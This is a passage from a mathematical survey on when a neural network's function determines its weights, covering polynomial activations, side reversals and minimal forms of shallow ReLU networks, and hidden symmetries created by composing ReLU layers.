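computes zero for every t, yet no affine symmetry lets us remove either of its units. Relations that involve several layers cause the failure of layer-by-layer reasoning in deep ReLU networks. The theory also leaves out relations whose right-hand side is a linear function of t, such as σ(t) − σ(−t) = t for softplus. Softplus is smooth, but its complex extension has logarithmic singularities instead of poles, so the proof for tanh does not carry over.

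### Why polynomial activations are easier to analyze

Polynomial activations let us count dimensions exactly. If the activation is z^r and the network has L weight matrices and no biases, each output is a polynomial of degree r^(L−1) in the inputs, and its coefficients are polynomials in the weights. The realization map is then a polynomial map between finite-dimensional spaces. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) points out that only polynomial activations keep the functions of a given architecture inside a finite-dimensional space.

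Two facts from algebraic geometry, the study of solution sets of polynomial equations, apply to such maps. First, a polynomial condition on the weights holds either for all parameters or only on a set of measure zero, so a single example where it fails shows that it fails for almost all parameters. Second, the dimension of the set of functions plus the dimension of a generic equivalence class equals the number of parameters p.

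With the activation z^r, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by any nonzero number s and dividing its outgoing weights by s^r leaves the network's function unchanged. ReLU has a similar symmetry, but s must be positive and the outgoing weights are divided by s. Each hidden unit therefore adds one dimension to the equivalence class. An architecture is finitely identifiable if a generic function it can represent has only finitely many parameter settings, up to permutations and rescalings.

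Low degrees can leave much more freedom. For two inputs, two hidden units, one output and r = 2,

x₁² + x₂² = (x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ)² + (x₁ sin θ − x₂ cos θ)²

for every angle θ, so the function has infinitely many parameters that are not related by permutation and rescaling. A second output generally removes this freedom, because the same hidden units must then fit two functions.

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give a general criterion. With n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs, where n₀ and n₁ are at least 2, generic weights are unique up to permutation and rescaling if r ≥ 2 and

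r ≥ (2n₁ − min(n₁, n₂)) / (min(n₀, n₁) − 1).

In the example, the right-hand side is 3 for one output and 2 for two outputs. The criterion comes from Kruskal's theorem, which gives a condition under which a tensor, an array of numbers with several indices, has a unique decomposition into a sum of products of vectors. Here the network's coefficients form the tensor, and each hidden unit contributes one product to the sum.

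### High degrees and pairs of layers

For deep networks, Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*, prove uniqueness at very high degrees. All widths except the output's must be at least 2. If the widest hidden layer has D units, generic weights are unique up to permutation and rescaling whenever

r > 6m² − 6m + 1, with m = 2D − 1.

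For D = 10 this means r > 2,053.

The proof works backward from the output layer. Let p₁, …, p_h be the inputs to the last hidden layer's units in one network, and q₁, …, q_h those in another network with the same function. For each output, a weighted sum of the powers p_j^r equals a weighted sum of the powers q_k^r. By a theorem of Newman and Slater, the r-th powers of polynomials are linearly independent if no two of the polynomials are proportional and r is large enough. So some p_j must be proportional to some q_k. We match these two units and repeat the argument until all the units are paired, then apply the same reasoning to the networks that compute the p_j and q_k.

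At lower degrees, Usevich and colleagues reduce a deep network to its pairs of consecutive weight matrices. Each pair forms a small network with one hidden layer. The deep network is finitely identifiable if every pair is finitely identifiable when its input width is replaced by the smallest width up to that point. For widths 2, 3, 3, 2, the first pair has widths 2, 3, 3 and needs r ≥ 3. The second pair counts as 2, 3, 2 instead of 3, 3, 2, so the criterion requires r ≥ 4 instead of r ≥ 2.

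The proof adds one layer at a time and shows that the matrix of derivatives of the function with respect to the weights has the largest possible rank. Having a lower rank is a polynomial condition, so it is enough to find one choice of weights that gives full rank. The proof constructs one in which the earlier layers have a simple form.

This result lowers the required degrees considerably. If all widths before the output are at least 2, degree 2h − 1 is sufficient for a hidden layer of h units, which is 19 for h = 10. If the widths never increase from layer to layer, degree 2 is sufficient everywhere, except that a network with a single output needs degree 3 in its last hidden layer. With degree r = 2, a layer that follows n units can have at most n(n + 1)/2 units, because that is the number of products of two of the n variables, including squares. Biases act like weights from an extra input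 that is always 1, and they raise the sufficient degree from 2h − 1 to 2h + 1.

The price of the lower degrees is that the conclusion for deep networks is only finite identifiability. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that generic weights are in fact unique up to permutation and rescaling. It is not enough for each pair of layers to be unique, as their own example demonstrates. The function with outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² has an obvious network whose first layer computes x₁ and x₂. But

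(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)²,

and both x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂ are combinations of (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². A network whose first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore has the same function. No permutation or rescaling relates the two networks, although every pair of layers in them is unique. The conjecture can still be true, because these are special parameters.

### Generic polynomials as activations

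An activation that mixes several powers restricts rescaling. For example, a unit with activation z² + z³ computes ab²x² + ab³x³. The ratio of the two coefficients is b, which then determines a. Shahverdi and colleagues prove a version of this for deep networks without biases in which every layer before the output has width at least 2. For a generic polynomial activation of sufficiently high degree, almost every function in the family comes from only finitely many parameter settings. The proof chooses an activation whose powers are very far apart, so that parts of the output coincide with the outputs of pure-power networks with the same weights. Only finitely many rescalings are compatible with all of these networks. The proof requires an enormous degree, but they expect that a much lower one would be enough. For convolutional networks with one channel per layer, which apply the same few weights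 at every position of the input, they show that a generic function comes from exactly one parameter setting.

Knowing that only finitely many parameters share a function does not determine which ones do. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this question to a conjecture in algebra. The conjecture is that if p₁, …, p_k are different nonconstant polynomials and σ is a generic polynomial whose degree is large enough for k, then σ(p₁), …, σ(p_k) are linearly independent. Networks without biases need only the version in which σ and all the p_i are zero at the origin. This version would imply that a parameter is identifiable up to permutation exactly when no hidden unit has all its incoming or all its outgoing weights equal to zero, and no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights.

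The August 2026 paper proved the conjecture for two polynomials and for any number of polynomials of bounded degree. This settled the case of networks with one hidden layer and that of deep networks whose activation degrees grow quickly from layer to layer. For two hidden layers of two units each, degrees of 32 and 714 are sufficient. The paper also gave specific activations that work at any depth, such as (z² + z)⁹ for networks with at most two units in each hidden layer. If p and q are different polynomials that vanish at the origin, then p² + p and q² + q are never proportional, so their ninth powers are independent by Newman and Slater's theorem.

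The case of a single generic activation at arbitrary depth remained open for two months. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves that the same characterization holds without biases if the degree is at least 10D² − 9D + 4, where D is the largest hidden width. This bound does not depend on depth and equals 914 for D = 10. Extending the result to networks with biases requires the constant function 1 to be independent of σ(p₁), …, σ(p_k) as well, which Kohn and colleagues leave as a conjecture.

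| Source | Activation | Architecture | Excluded parameters | Remaining symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fefferman and Markel | tanh | fully connected, any depth | zero weights or biases, biases of equal size in a layer, certain weight ratios | permutations, sign flips |
| *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* | tanh | any feedforward network | constant or unused units, units equal up to sign | permutations, sign flips |
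| Finkel and colleagues | z^r, r very large | no biases, widths at least 2 before the output | a set of measure zero | permutations, rescalings |
| Usevich and colleagues | z^r | every pair of layers finitely identifiable | a set of measure zero | permutations, rescalings, perhaps finitely many other choices |
| Shahverdi and colleagues | generic polynomial of very high degree | no biases, widths at least 2 before the output | a set of measure zero | finitely many parameters in all |
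| *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* | generic polynomial with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least 10D² − 9D + 4 | no biases | units with all incoming or all outgoing weights zero, duplicated units | permutations |

We can tell whether a given tanh network is one of the excluded cases by inspecting its weights. A theorem that excludes an unspecified set of measure zero does not give us such a test, and the exceptions can look quite ordinary. In the example with two different first layers, every weight of the obvious network is 0, 1 or −1.

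## ReLU networks with one hidden layer

The uniqueness proof for tanh networks locates each unit by its poles. A ReLU unit has no poles, but its bend also locates it. In this section, [z]₊ means max(0, z), and a linear function may include a constant term.

### Boundaries and slope jumps

The unit a[b·x + c]₊ switches on at the boundary b·x + c = 0, which is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a hyperplane in general. The unit's output is zero on one side of the boundary and linear with gradient ab on the other.

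If we cross the boundary at right angles, the slope in the direction of travel rises by a‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The rise is the same at every point of the boundary, in both directions of travel, and whichever side is active. For example, as x increases past 1, the slope rises by 6 for both 2[3x − 3]₊, where it goes from 0 to 6, and 2[3 − 3x]₊, where it goes from −6 to 0.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that the function is determined by the boundaries where it bends, how its slope changes across them, and its linear formula on any one region. Two parameter settings compute the same function exactly when these data agree, so we can test whether two networks compute the same function without searching through possible symmetries.

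The jump at a unit's boundary determines only the product a‖b‖, which is why rescaling has no effect, and it doesn't determine which side of the boundary is active. If the h units of a network have different boundaries, there are 2^h ways to choose their active sides. The resulting functions all have the same bends, so they can differ only by a linear function.

### Reversing the active side

The linear function comes from the identity

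[z]₊ − [−z]₊ = z,

which holds because one of the two terms on the left is always zero. With z = b·x + c it gives

a[b·x + c]₊ = a[−b·x − c]₊ + a(b·x + c).

Negating the incoming weight and bias reverses the side on which the unit is active. Unlike a tanh sign flip, this leaves the outgoing weight as it was, and it requires an extra term a(b·x + c). As noted earlier, the output bias cannot supply this term for a single unit. When we reverse several units together, however, the parts that vary with x may cancel:

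[x − 1]₊ − [x]₊ = −1 + [1 − x]₊ − [−x]₊.

| x | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 + 0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 0 − 0 = −1 |

Both sides change slope by the same amounts at 0 and 1, so checking that they agree at two inputs would have been enough to prove the identity.

In general, reversing a set S of units preserves the function, with only the output bias compensating, exactly when

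Σ a_i b_i = 0, with the sum over the units in S.

The output bias then changes from d to d + Σ a_i c_i. In the example, the products a_i b_i are 1 and −1, and the bias changes by 1·(−1) + (−1)·0 = −1.

With several inputs the condition is a vector equation. Two units can satisfy it only if their boundaries are parallel, but three units with boundaries in different directions can satisfy it too. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives the example

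[x₁ + x₂ − 2]₊ + [−x₁ − 1]₊ + [−x₂ − 1]₊ − 6.

The incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero and the biases add up to −4, so reversing all three units and changing the output bias to −10 gives the same function. This contradicts a lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick. The example satisfies the lemma's geometric conditions, so according to the lemma, only permutations and rescalings could relate two parameters for this function. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether these conditions still guarantee uniqueness among nearby parameters.

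The condition for a reversal fails for almost all parameters, but it can nearly hold. If Σ a_i b_i over a set of units is a small vector v instead of zero, reversing the set and adjusting the output bias changes the function only by v·x. Take a network with one input and 20 units whose products a_i b_i are independent standard normal draws. The units form 1,048,575 nonempty sets, and the sum for at least one of them usually lies within 0.0001 of zero. Reversing that set changes the output by at most 0.0001 on inputs between −1 and 1, although the weights change substantially. Sums this small are much rarer in networks with many inputs, because every coordinate must be small.

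### Dead units, shared boundaries and linear groups

A dead unit is never active. If x can take any value, a unit with nonzero incoming weights b is active for some x, so a dead unit must have b = 0 and bias c ≤ 0. A unit with b = 0 and c > 0 is always active, but it contributes only the constant ac to the network's output.

Two units share a boundary if the incoming weight and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. If the multiple s is positive, the units are active on the same side and

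a₁[z]₊ + a₂[sz]₊ = (a₁ + sa₂)[z]₊,

so one unit can replace both. If they are active on opposite sides, we can rescale the second unit so that its input is −z, and then

a₁[z]₊ + a₂[−z]₊ = (a₁ + a₂)[z]₊ − a₂z.

This is one ReLU unit plus a linear function. If a₂ = −a₁, the bend disappears and the pair computes the linear function a₁z.

Several such pairs can cancel one another. Petzka and colleagues give a network with six units that computes zero everywhere:

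[x]₊ − [−x]₊ + [y]₊ − [−y]₊ − [x + y]₊ + [−x − y]₊ = x + y − (x + y) = 0.

None of the six units is constant, and no two are active on the same region. Removing constant units and merging duplicates, which is enough to reduce any tanh network, would therefore leave this network unchanged.

*On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) shows that a minimal network for a function that bends along n boundaries has n, n + 1 or n + 2 hidden units. Each boundary requires at least one unit. Suppose we place one unit with the right jump on each boundary and choose the side on which it is active. The sum of these units then differs from the desired function by a linear function with some gradient v. If v = 0 for some choice of sides, n units are enough. If v is never zero but is a multiple of one unit's incoming weights for some choice, adding a second unit on the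 opposite side of that boundary supplies the missing part, for a total of n + 1. Otherwise we need to add the pair [v·x]₊ − [−v·x]₊, for a total of n + 2. For example, the function [x₁]₊ + x₂ bends along one line and needs three units.

*Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) gives an exact criterion for whether a network is minimal. It applies after we remove constant units and merge units that share a boundary and a side. The network is then irreducible if no boundary carries two units, and reducible if three or more boundaries do. With one or two such boundaries, the answer depends on whether certain sums of the vectors a_i b_i cancel.

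Even an irreducible ReLU network may have more freedom than permutation and rescaling provide. The function f(x) = x needs two units, and

x = [x + t]₊ − [−x − t]₊ − t

for every t. The shared boundary can be anywhere, because the function does not bend there. By Sussmann's theorem, this cannot happen in an irreducible tanh network.

### The classifications of Petzka and Ramakrishnan

Petzka and colleagues classified the equivalent parameters of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output in 2020. They first remove constant units and merge units that share a boundary and a side. They then rewrite each opposite pair as one ReLU unit plus a linear function, and add all these linear functions to the output bias. This produces the form

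N(x) + Σ a_i[b_i·x + c_i]₊,

where N is linear and all the boundaries differ. Two networks in this form that compute the same function are related by permutations, rescalings and side reversals, where each reversal adds a_i(b_i·x + c_i) to N.

If N is constant, we recover the condition for reversals that the output bias alone compensates. Petzka and colleagues conclude that two networks that compute the same function can differ only by permutations and rescalings if, in both networks, no unit is constant, all boundaries differ, and no nonempty set of units satisfies Σ a_i b_i = 0. They also extend the classification to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a number μ instead of setting them to zero. Reversing such a unit leaves (1 + μ)z instead of z.

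Ramakrishnan's classification starts by subtracting one network from the other. If the two functions are equal, the combined network computes zero and cannot bend anywhere. Choose a unit in it and follow a line that crosses this unit's boundary at a point on no other boundary. Near that point every other unit is linear, except one that may share the boundary from the opposite side. Only that unit can cancel the bend. After merging and rescaling, the combined network is therefore either empty or consists entirely of pairs

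[b_i·x + c_i]₊ − [−b_i·x − c_i]₊.

Each pair equals b_i·x + c_i, so the b_i must add up to zero, and the sum of the c_i must cancel the remaining output bias. The identity [z]₊ − [−z]₊ = z is thus the only source of symmetries beyond permutation, rescaling and the removal or merging of units.

For networks with one output, this agrees with the earlier classification. Ramakrishnan also covers networks with several outputs, where two parameters are equivalent exactly when they are equivalent for each output. Reversing a unit then adds a linear term to every output it feeds, and these terms must cancel in all the outputs at once.

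The later theorem about uniqueness also needs conditions on only one of the two networks. If that network meets them, every parameter of the same width that computes its function is a permuted and rescaled copy. The conditions are that every outgoing weight is nonzero, all boundaries differ, and

Σ β_i a_i b_i ≠ 0

for every choice of coefficients β_i from −1, 0 and 1, except all zeros. They exclude only the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations, so almost all parameters are identifiable.

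These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. In [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊, both products a_i b_i equal 1, so combining them with coefficients 1 and −1 gives zero and the theorem does not apply. But a reversal always adds the products with coefficient 1, and the possible sums here are 1, 1 and 2. None of these is zero, so no reversal is possible and the parameter is identifiable.

Ramakrishnan also provides a program that merges units, scales the outgoing weights to 1 or −1 and sorts the result. For instance, with z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, it turns 2[4z]₊ + 3[z]₊ into [11z]₊. Parameters with the same resulting form compute the same function, but the converse fails because the program does not account for side reversals.

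Checking whether a single network allows a reversal can be much harder than comparing two networks. With one input and integer weights, it means deciding whether some of the numbers a_i b_i add up to zero, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem.

### When the model has more units than the true network

Statisticians usually ask which parameters of a model reproduce the network that generated the data. Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, describes a 2021 master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, that examines how the posterior distribution of small ReLU networks changes with the true distribution. To do this, the thesis classifies the set of true parameters W₀, which here contains all parameters that give exactly the true function.

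The true network has r units, the model has h ≥ r, and both have two inputs and one output. The true network is minimal, and each of its units has its own boundary. If h = r, the model must have one unit on each true boundary. W₀ then consists of the permuted and rescaled copies of the true parameter, together with reversed copies for every set of units with Σ a_i b_i = 0.

If h > r, each true boundary still needs at least one unit. Carroll allows an excess unit either to be constant, with zero incoming or outgoing weights, or to share a true boundary. The slope jumps of the units on a boundary must then add up to the true jump. For example, a model with two units can represent [x]₊ as

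[wx]₊ + [(1 − w)x]₊, for 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

At the ends of this line one unit is constant, and in between both units share the boundary at zero.

These are the only options with one excess unit, because a single unit on a new boundary would leave a bend in the network's output. With two or more excess units, a full description of W₀ must also include groups of units that cancel each other, like those in tanh networks.

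### Bounded inputs

Carroll's proof allows inputs anywhere in the plane, but data often come from a bounded region. Bends outside that region then have no effect on the distribution, which makes W₀ larger.

Consider one unit a[bx + c]₊ with inputs between −1 and 1. It is dead on this interval if c ≤ −|b| and always active if c ≥ |b|. If the true function is zero, every parameter with output bias zero and c ≤ −|b| belongs to W₀, whatever the value of a. Dead units fill a quarter of the (b, c) plane, whereas with inputs from the whole real line they would fill only a half-line, because b would have to be 0. Always active units fill another quarter, so if b and c are independent standard normal draws, the unit bends inside the interval with probability 1/2.

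A unit that is always active on the data is called a linear unit. It has more freedom than an ordinary ReLU unit, because we can raise its bias by t and lower the output bias by at without any effect, as long as the unit stays active. It can also absorb the linear function that a side reversal leaves behind. For −1 < x < 1,

[x]₊ + [x + 3]₊ = [−x]₊ + [2x + 3]₊.

At x = 0.5 both sides equal 4, and at x = −0.5 both equal 2.5. Outside the region they can differ. For example, at x = −2 the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. This reversal still works after any small change to the weights if the linear unit's weights are adjusted slightly, unlike a reversal that only the output bias compensates.

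Later layers of a deep ReLU network also have restricted inputs, because ReLU outputs are never negative. On nonnegative inputs, a unit is linear if its incoming weights and bias are all nonnegative, and dead if none of them is positive. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe which parameters of a single layer with such inputs are equivalent. For generic parameters with one output and at least two inputs, one linear unit can compensate for a reversal only if the slopes it must supply all have the same sign. Two linear units can compensate for any reversal, because every vector is the difference of two vectors with nonnegative entries. Composing layers can also hide first-layer boundaries, which requires a separate analysis.

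A bounded set of inputs may still be enough to identify a particular network. According to Xia and Xu, Stock and Gribonval showed that if a network meets certain structural conditions, its outputs on a suitable union of small balls determine its weights up to permutation and rescaling.

Xia and Xu prove that finitely many inputs can distinguish a given irreducible network from all others with the same number of units. However, no single finite set of inputs works for all ReLU networks with a given number of units, if that number is at least two. For any finite set, we can place the boundaries of two different networks beyond the inputs, so that every unit outputs zero on all of them. For tanh networks, a fixed finite set exists for each number of units, because a tanh unit with nonzero incoming weights is not constant on any region.

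## Deep ReLU networks: symmetries created by composing layers

A ReLU unit in a second hidden layer also has a boundary, but it is usually not straight. The unit's input depends on the outputs of the first layer, so the boundary can change direction wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit. Researchers call it a bent hyperplane. The bends contain information about the weights, and when later layers keep some bends from affecting the network's output, the function may no longer determine the weights.

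### Reading the weights from the bends

Take two inputs, the first-layer units h₁ = [x₁]₊ and h₂ = [x₂]₊, and one second-layer unit:

f(x) = [h₁ + 2h₂ − 1]₊.

The boundary of the second-layer unit has three pieces:

| Region | Active first-layer units | Second-layer boundary |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | unit 1 | x₁ = 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | units 1 and 2 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | unit 2 | x₂ = ½ |
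| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | none | none |

It runs vertically up to (1, 0), slants to (0, ½) and continues horizontally to the left.

If we can evaluate f but don't know its formula, we first need to find out which layer each bend comes from. Three pieces meet at (1, 0): the vertical piece, the slanted piece, and the part of the line x₂ = 0 to the right of the point. Each of the first two has a region on one side where f is constant. The third does not, so it belongs to the earlier layer. The rest of the line x₂ = 0 is invisible because the second-layer unit is off there. If another second-layer unit were active at this point, we would see four pieces, and the two that form a straight line would belong to the earlier layer.

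The angle of the bend then gives the weights. The vertical piece is perpendicular to (1, 0) and the slanted piece to (1, 2). Crossing x₂ = 0 switches only unit 2 on or off, so the gradient of the second-layer unit's input can change only by a multiple of (0, 1). Here it changes by 2·(0, 1), so the weight from unit 2 is twice the weight from unit 1. The vertical piece is parallel to unit 1's boundary, so only unit 1 is active there, and we know on which side of its boundary each first-layer unit is active. The second-layer unit's input is zero at (1, 0), where h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so its bias is minus the weight from unit 1.

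Rolnick and Kording published a procedure of this kind for deep networks in 2020. Grillo and Montúfar restate its guarantee with two conditions. On some region of the input space, the boundaries of any two units in adjacent layers must cross, and every piece of every boundary must be visible as a bend in the function. If two networks meet these conditions and compute the same function, their weights agree up to permutation and positive rescaling in every hidden layer except the last. In the last hidden layer, the procedure does not determine which side of its boundary each unit is active on.

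Side reversals like those in networks with one hidden layer can leave the function unchanged. For generic weights, however, the linear functions that the reversals introduce cannot cancel, so only one choice of sides is possible.

### Identifiable parameters in almost every architecture

The guarantee does not specify which architectures have parameters that meet the conditions. Phuong and Lampert's 2020 theorem covers only architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before it. In 2023, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick treated architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Neither result covers a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two and four units, and one output. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers this network, because it provides an open set of identifiable parameters whenever the input and hidden layers have width at least two.

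The proof constructs a suitable network one layer at a time. Within a chosen region, the boundaries of a layer's units are almost parallel and do not meet, so they cut the region into slabs. The units' active sides face different directions, so that at least one unit is active at every input under consideration. This keeps the earlier boundaries visible, since they could disappear only where a whole layer outputs zero. The boundaries of the next layer all lie close to a single hyperplane that passes through every slab, so each crosses every boundary of the previous layer. These properties survive small changes to the weights, so they hold on an open set of parameters.

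The last step is to exclude all other parameters with the same function. The visible bends depend only on the function, so any generic parameter that computes it has the same pattern of crossings and also meets the conditions of the guarantee. Non-generic parameters could still compute the same function, but these parameters form a set of lower dimension, and so do their functions. Removing every parameter that shares a function with a non-generic one therefore still leaves an open set.

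The bends also limit how shallow an equivalent network can be. If one unit's boundary bends where it crosses another's, the unit whose boundary bends must lie in a later layer than the other in every generic network that computes the function. Grillo and Montúfar deduce that most architectures have an open set of parameters whose functions no shallower network with generic parameters can compute, however wide.

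### Functional dimension

For a given parameter and a finite list of inputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the p weights and biases. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights and biases alter these outputs. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest such rank over all parameters and finite lists of inputs.

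Rescaling a hidden unit moves the parameters in one direction without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of parameters p minus the number of hidden units. When the input and hidden layers have width at least two, the functional dimension equals this bound on an open set of identifiable parameters, because nothing else reduces it there.

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output has p = 15 parameters, 6 in each hidden layer and 3 in the output layer. With 4 hidden units, its functional dimension is 11.

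*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) relates the same number, p − H, to the covering number, which measures how rich a class of functions is. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. If the weights are bounded, it grows like ε^−(p − H) as ε shrinks, where H is the number of hidden units. In the example, halving ε therefore multiplies the covering number by roughly 2¹¹ = 2,048, rather than the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 that counting all 15 parameters would suggest. Permutations don't affect the exponent, but they reduce the upper bound by a constant factor, here 2!·2! = 4. The theory also covers convolutional and residual networks, where H counts the channels that can be rescaled. Numerical measurements of the Jacobian's rank in all three types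 of network illustrate the value p − H.

The functional dimension is the maximum rank, and the rank can be much lower in other parts of the parameter space. If the six incoming weights and biases of the two second-layer units in the example are all negative, both units are dead and the network's output is constant. Only the output bias then has any effect, so the rank is 1. This is the case in 1/64 of the parameter space.

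Deng and colleagues prove that permutations and positive rescalings generate every function-preserving transformation of the whole parameter space that is quasianalytic, a class somewhat larger than the analytic ones. Any other continuous freedom must therefore come from hidden symmetries rather than an overlooked global symmetry.

### How a second layer can hide a boundary

One hidden symmetry arises only when layers are composed. If no second-layer unit is active anywhere on a first-layer unit's boundary, the function does not bend there, and the boundary may be free to move. Gegenfurtner and colleagues consider networks with two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two first-layer units. They prove that, for generic parameters, the function determines a first-layer unit's boundary if some second-layer unit is active somewhere on it.

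Keep h₁ = [x₁]₊ and h₂ = [x₂]₊, and let the second layer and the output be

u₁ = [2h₁ − h₂ − 2]₊, u₂ = [h₁ − 3h₂ − 3]₊, f = u₁ + u₂.

Both second-layer units have a positive weight from unit 1, and their other weights and biases are negative. On the line x₁ = 0, unit 1 outputs zero, so both second-layer units are off there and close to the line. The network's output therefore has no bend at x₁ = 0, even though unit 1's output does.

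Now increase unit 1's bias from 0 to t and lower each second-layer bias by t times that unit's weight from unit 1:

h₁ = [x₁ + t]₊, u₁ = [2h₁ − h₂ − 2 − 2t]₊, u₂ = [h₁ − 3h₂ − 3 − t]₊.

If unit 1 is active both before and after the change, its output rises by t and the new biases cancel the increase exactly. If unit 1 is inactive before or after the change, each second-layer unit must output zero both times. It does so as long as its new bias is not positive, because a positive input could then come only from unit 1. The new biases are −2 − 2t and −3 − t, and neither is positive when t ≥ −1.

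The following table lists the outputs (u₁, u₂) for three values of t:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| (4, 1) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The boundary of unit 1 is the line x₁ = −t, so it can lie at x₁ = 1 or anywhere to the left. At t = −1.5 the bias of u₁ is 1, and the unit is active where it should be off. Neither permutation nor rescaling can move a boundary, so varying t gives an additional free direction, and the rank of the Jacobian here is at most 10 instead of 11.

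The boundary can shift but not rotate. Below the x₁-axis, the boundaries of the two second-layer units are x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 3. These lines are parallel, which reveals the direction of unit 1's boundary. A second layer with only one unit provides no such pair, and the direction can change too. If p and q now stand for the inputs of two first-layer units, then

[[p]₊ − [q]₊ − 1]₊ = [[p − q]₊ − [−q]₊ − 1]₊.

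For p = 4 and q = 1 both sides equal 2, and for p = 4 and q = −2 both equal 3. The right-hand side reverses the second unit and gives the hidden unit a new direction. If the first layer has n₁ units, we can reverse any subset of the n₁ − 1 units that are not hidden. This gives 2^(n₁−1) versions of the network, and we can shift the hidden boundary in each.

Under gradient flow, rescaling symmetry keeps the difference between the squared norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights constant. The hiding symmetry also constrains the gradient. In the example at t = 0, the rate of change of unit 1's bias equals 2 times that of u₁'s bias plus 1 times that of u₂'s bias. But the factors 2 and 1 are themselves weights that change during training, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this relation does not lead to a conserved quantity.

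### A test based on signs

For some architectures, the signs of the second-layer weights and biases are enough to tell whether a generic parameter is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues consider networks with d inputs and hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, where 2 ≤ n₁ ≤ d. They call these three-layer bottleneck networks, counting the output layer as the third. Since n₁ ≤ d, the first layer of a generic network can output every combination of nonnegative numbers. A generic parameter is then non-identifiable exactly when at least one of the following holds:

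- Some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is linear.
- For some first-layer unit j, every second-layer unit has a positive weight from j, and all its other incoming weights and its bias are negative. The second layer then hides j's boundary.

The test doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights, or on the weights of the first and output layers at all. The proof compares generic parameters only with one another, so it doesn't rule out that a generic parameter shares its function with an unrelated non-generic one. But the dimension argument of Grillo and Montúfar also applies here, and it shows that this can happen only for a measure-zero set of the parameters that pass the test.

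The test lets us calculate how common identifiable parameters are. In a ball around the origin, every sign pattern occupies the same volume. With n₁ = n₂ = 2, each second-layer unit has two incoming weights and a bias, which gives 8 sign patterns. Six of them are neither all negative nor all positive, so the probability that neither unit is dead or linear is (3/4)² = 36/64. This includes the two cases in which the second layer hides a boundary, one for each first-layer unit, and each has probability 1/64. The identifiable fraction is therefore

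(3/4)² − 2/64 = 34/64 = 17/32,

or about 53%. The same calculation for general widths gives

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁·2^(−n₂(n₁+1)).

| First-layer units n₁ | Second-layer units n₂ | Identifiable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.376 |

A unit with more incoming weights is less likely to have the same sign everywhere, so widening the first layer raises the fraction. Widening the second layer lowers it, because a single dead or linear unit makes the parameter non-identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give simpler bounds, which put the fraction between about 0.990 and 0.995 for n₁ = n₂ = 10 and between 0.375 and 0.766 for n₁ = n₂ = 2.

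These fractions describe random weights with independent signs, and training may favor some sign patterns over others. The test also doesn't apply to first layers with more units than inputs. Such a layer cannot produce every combination of nonnegative outputs, so we may be able to change some of a second-layer unit's weights without affecting its behavior on the outputs the first layer can produce.

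### Minimal networks with free parameters

A deep network is minimal if we cannot narrow any hidden layer without changing the function the network computes, widening another layer, or adding a new one. Unlike a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer, a minimal ReLU network need not be identifiable. The hiding example shows this for deep networks.

In the hiding example, the network could not represent f with one fewer unit in either hidden layer. With only one first-layer unit, the function would depend on a single linear combination of x₁ and x₂, so its gradients would all be parallel. But the gradient of f is (3, 0) at (4, −1) and (2, −1) at (4, 1).

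A network with only one second-layer unit cannot represent f. Such a network would have the form a[z]₊ + d, where z is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Since f has minimum 0 and no upper limit, a would have to be positive. Wherever f is above its minimum, it could then bend only where z does, along straight lines. But f bends along the boundary of u₂, which has a corner at (3, 0), where f equals 4. The boundary follows x₁ = 3 below the x₁-axis and x₁ = 3 + 3x₂ above it.

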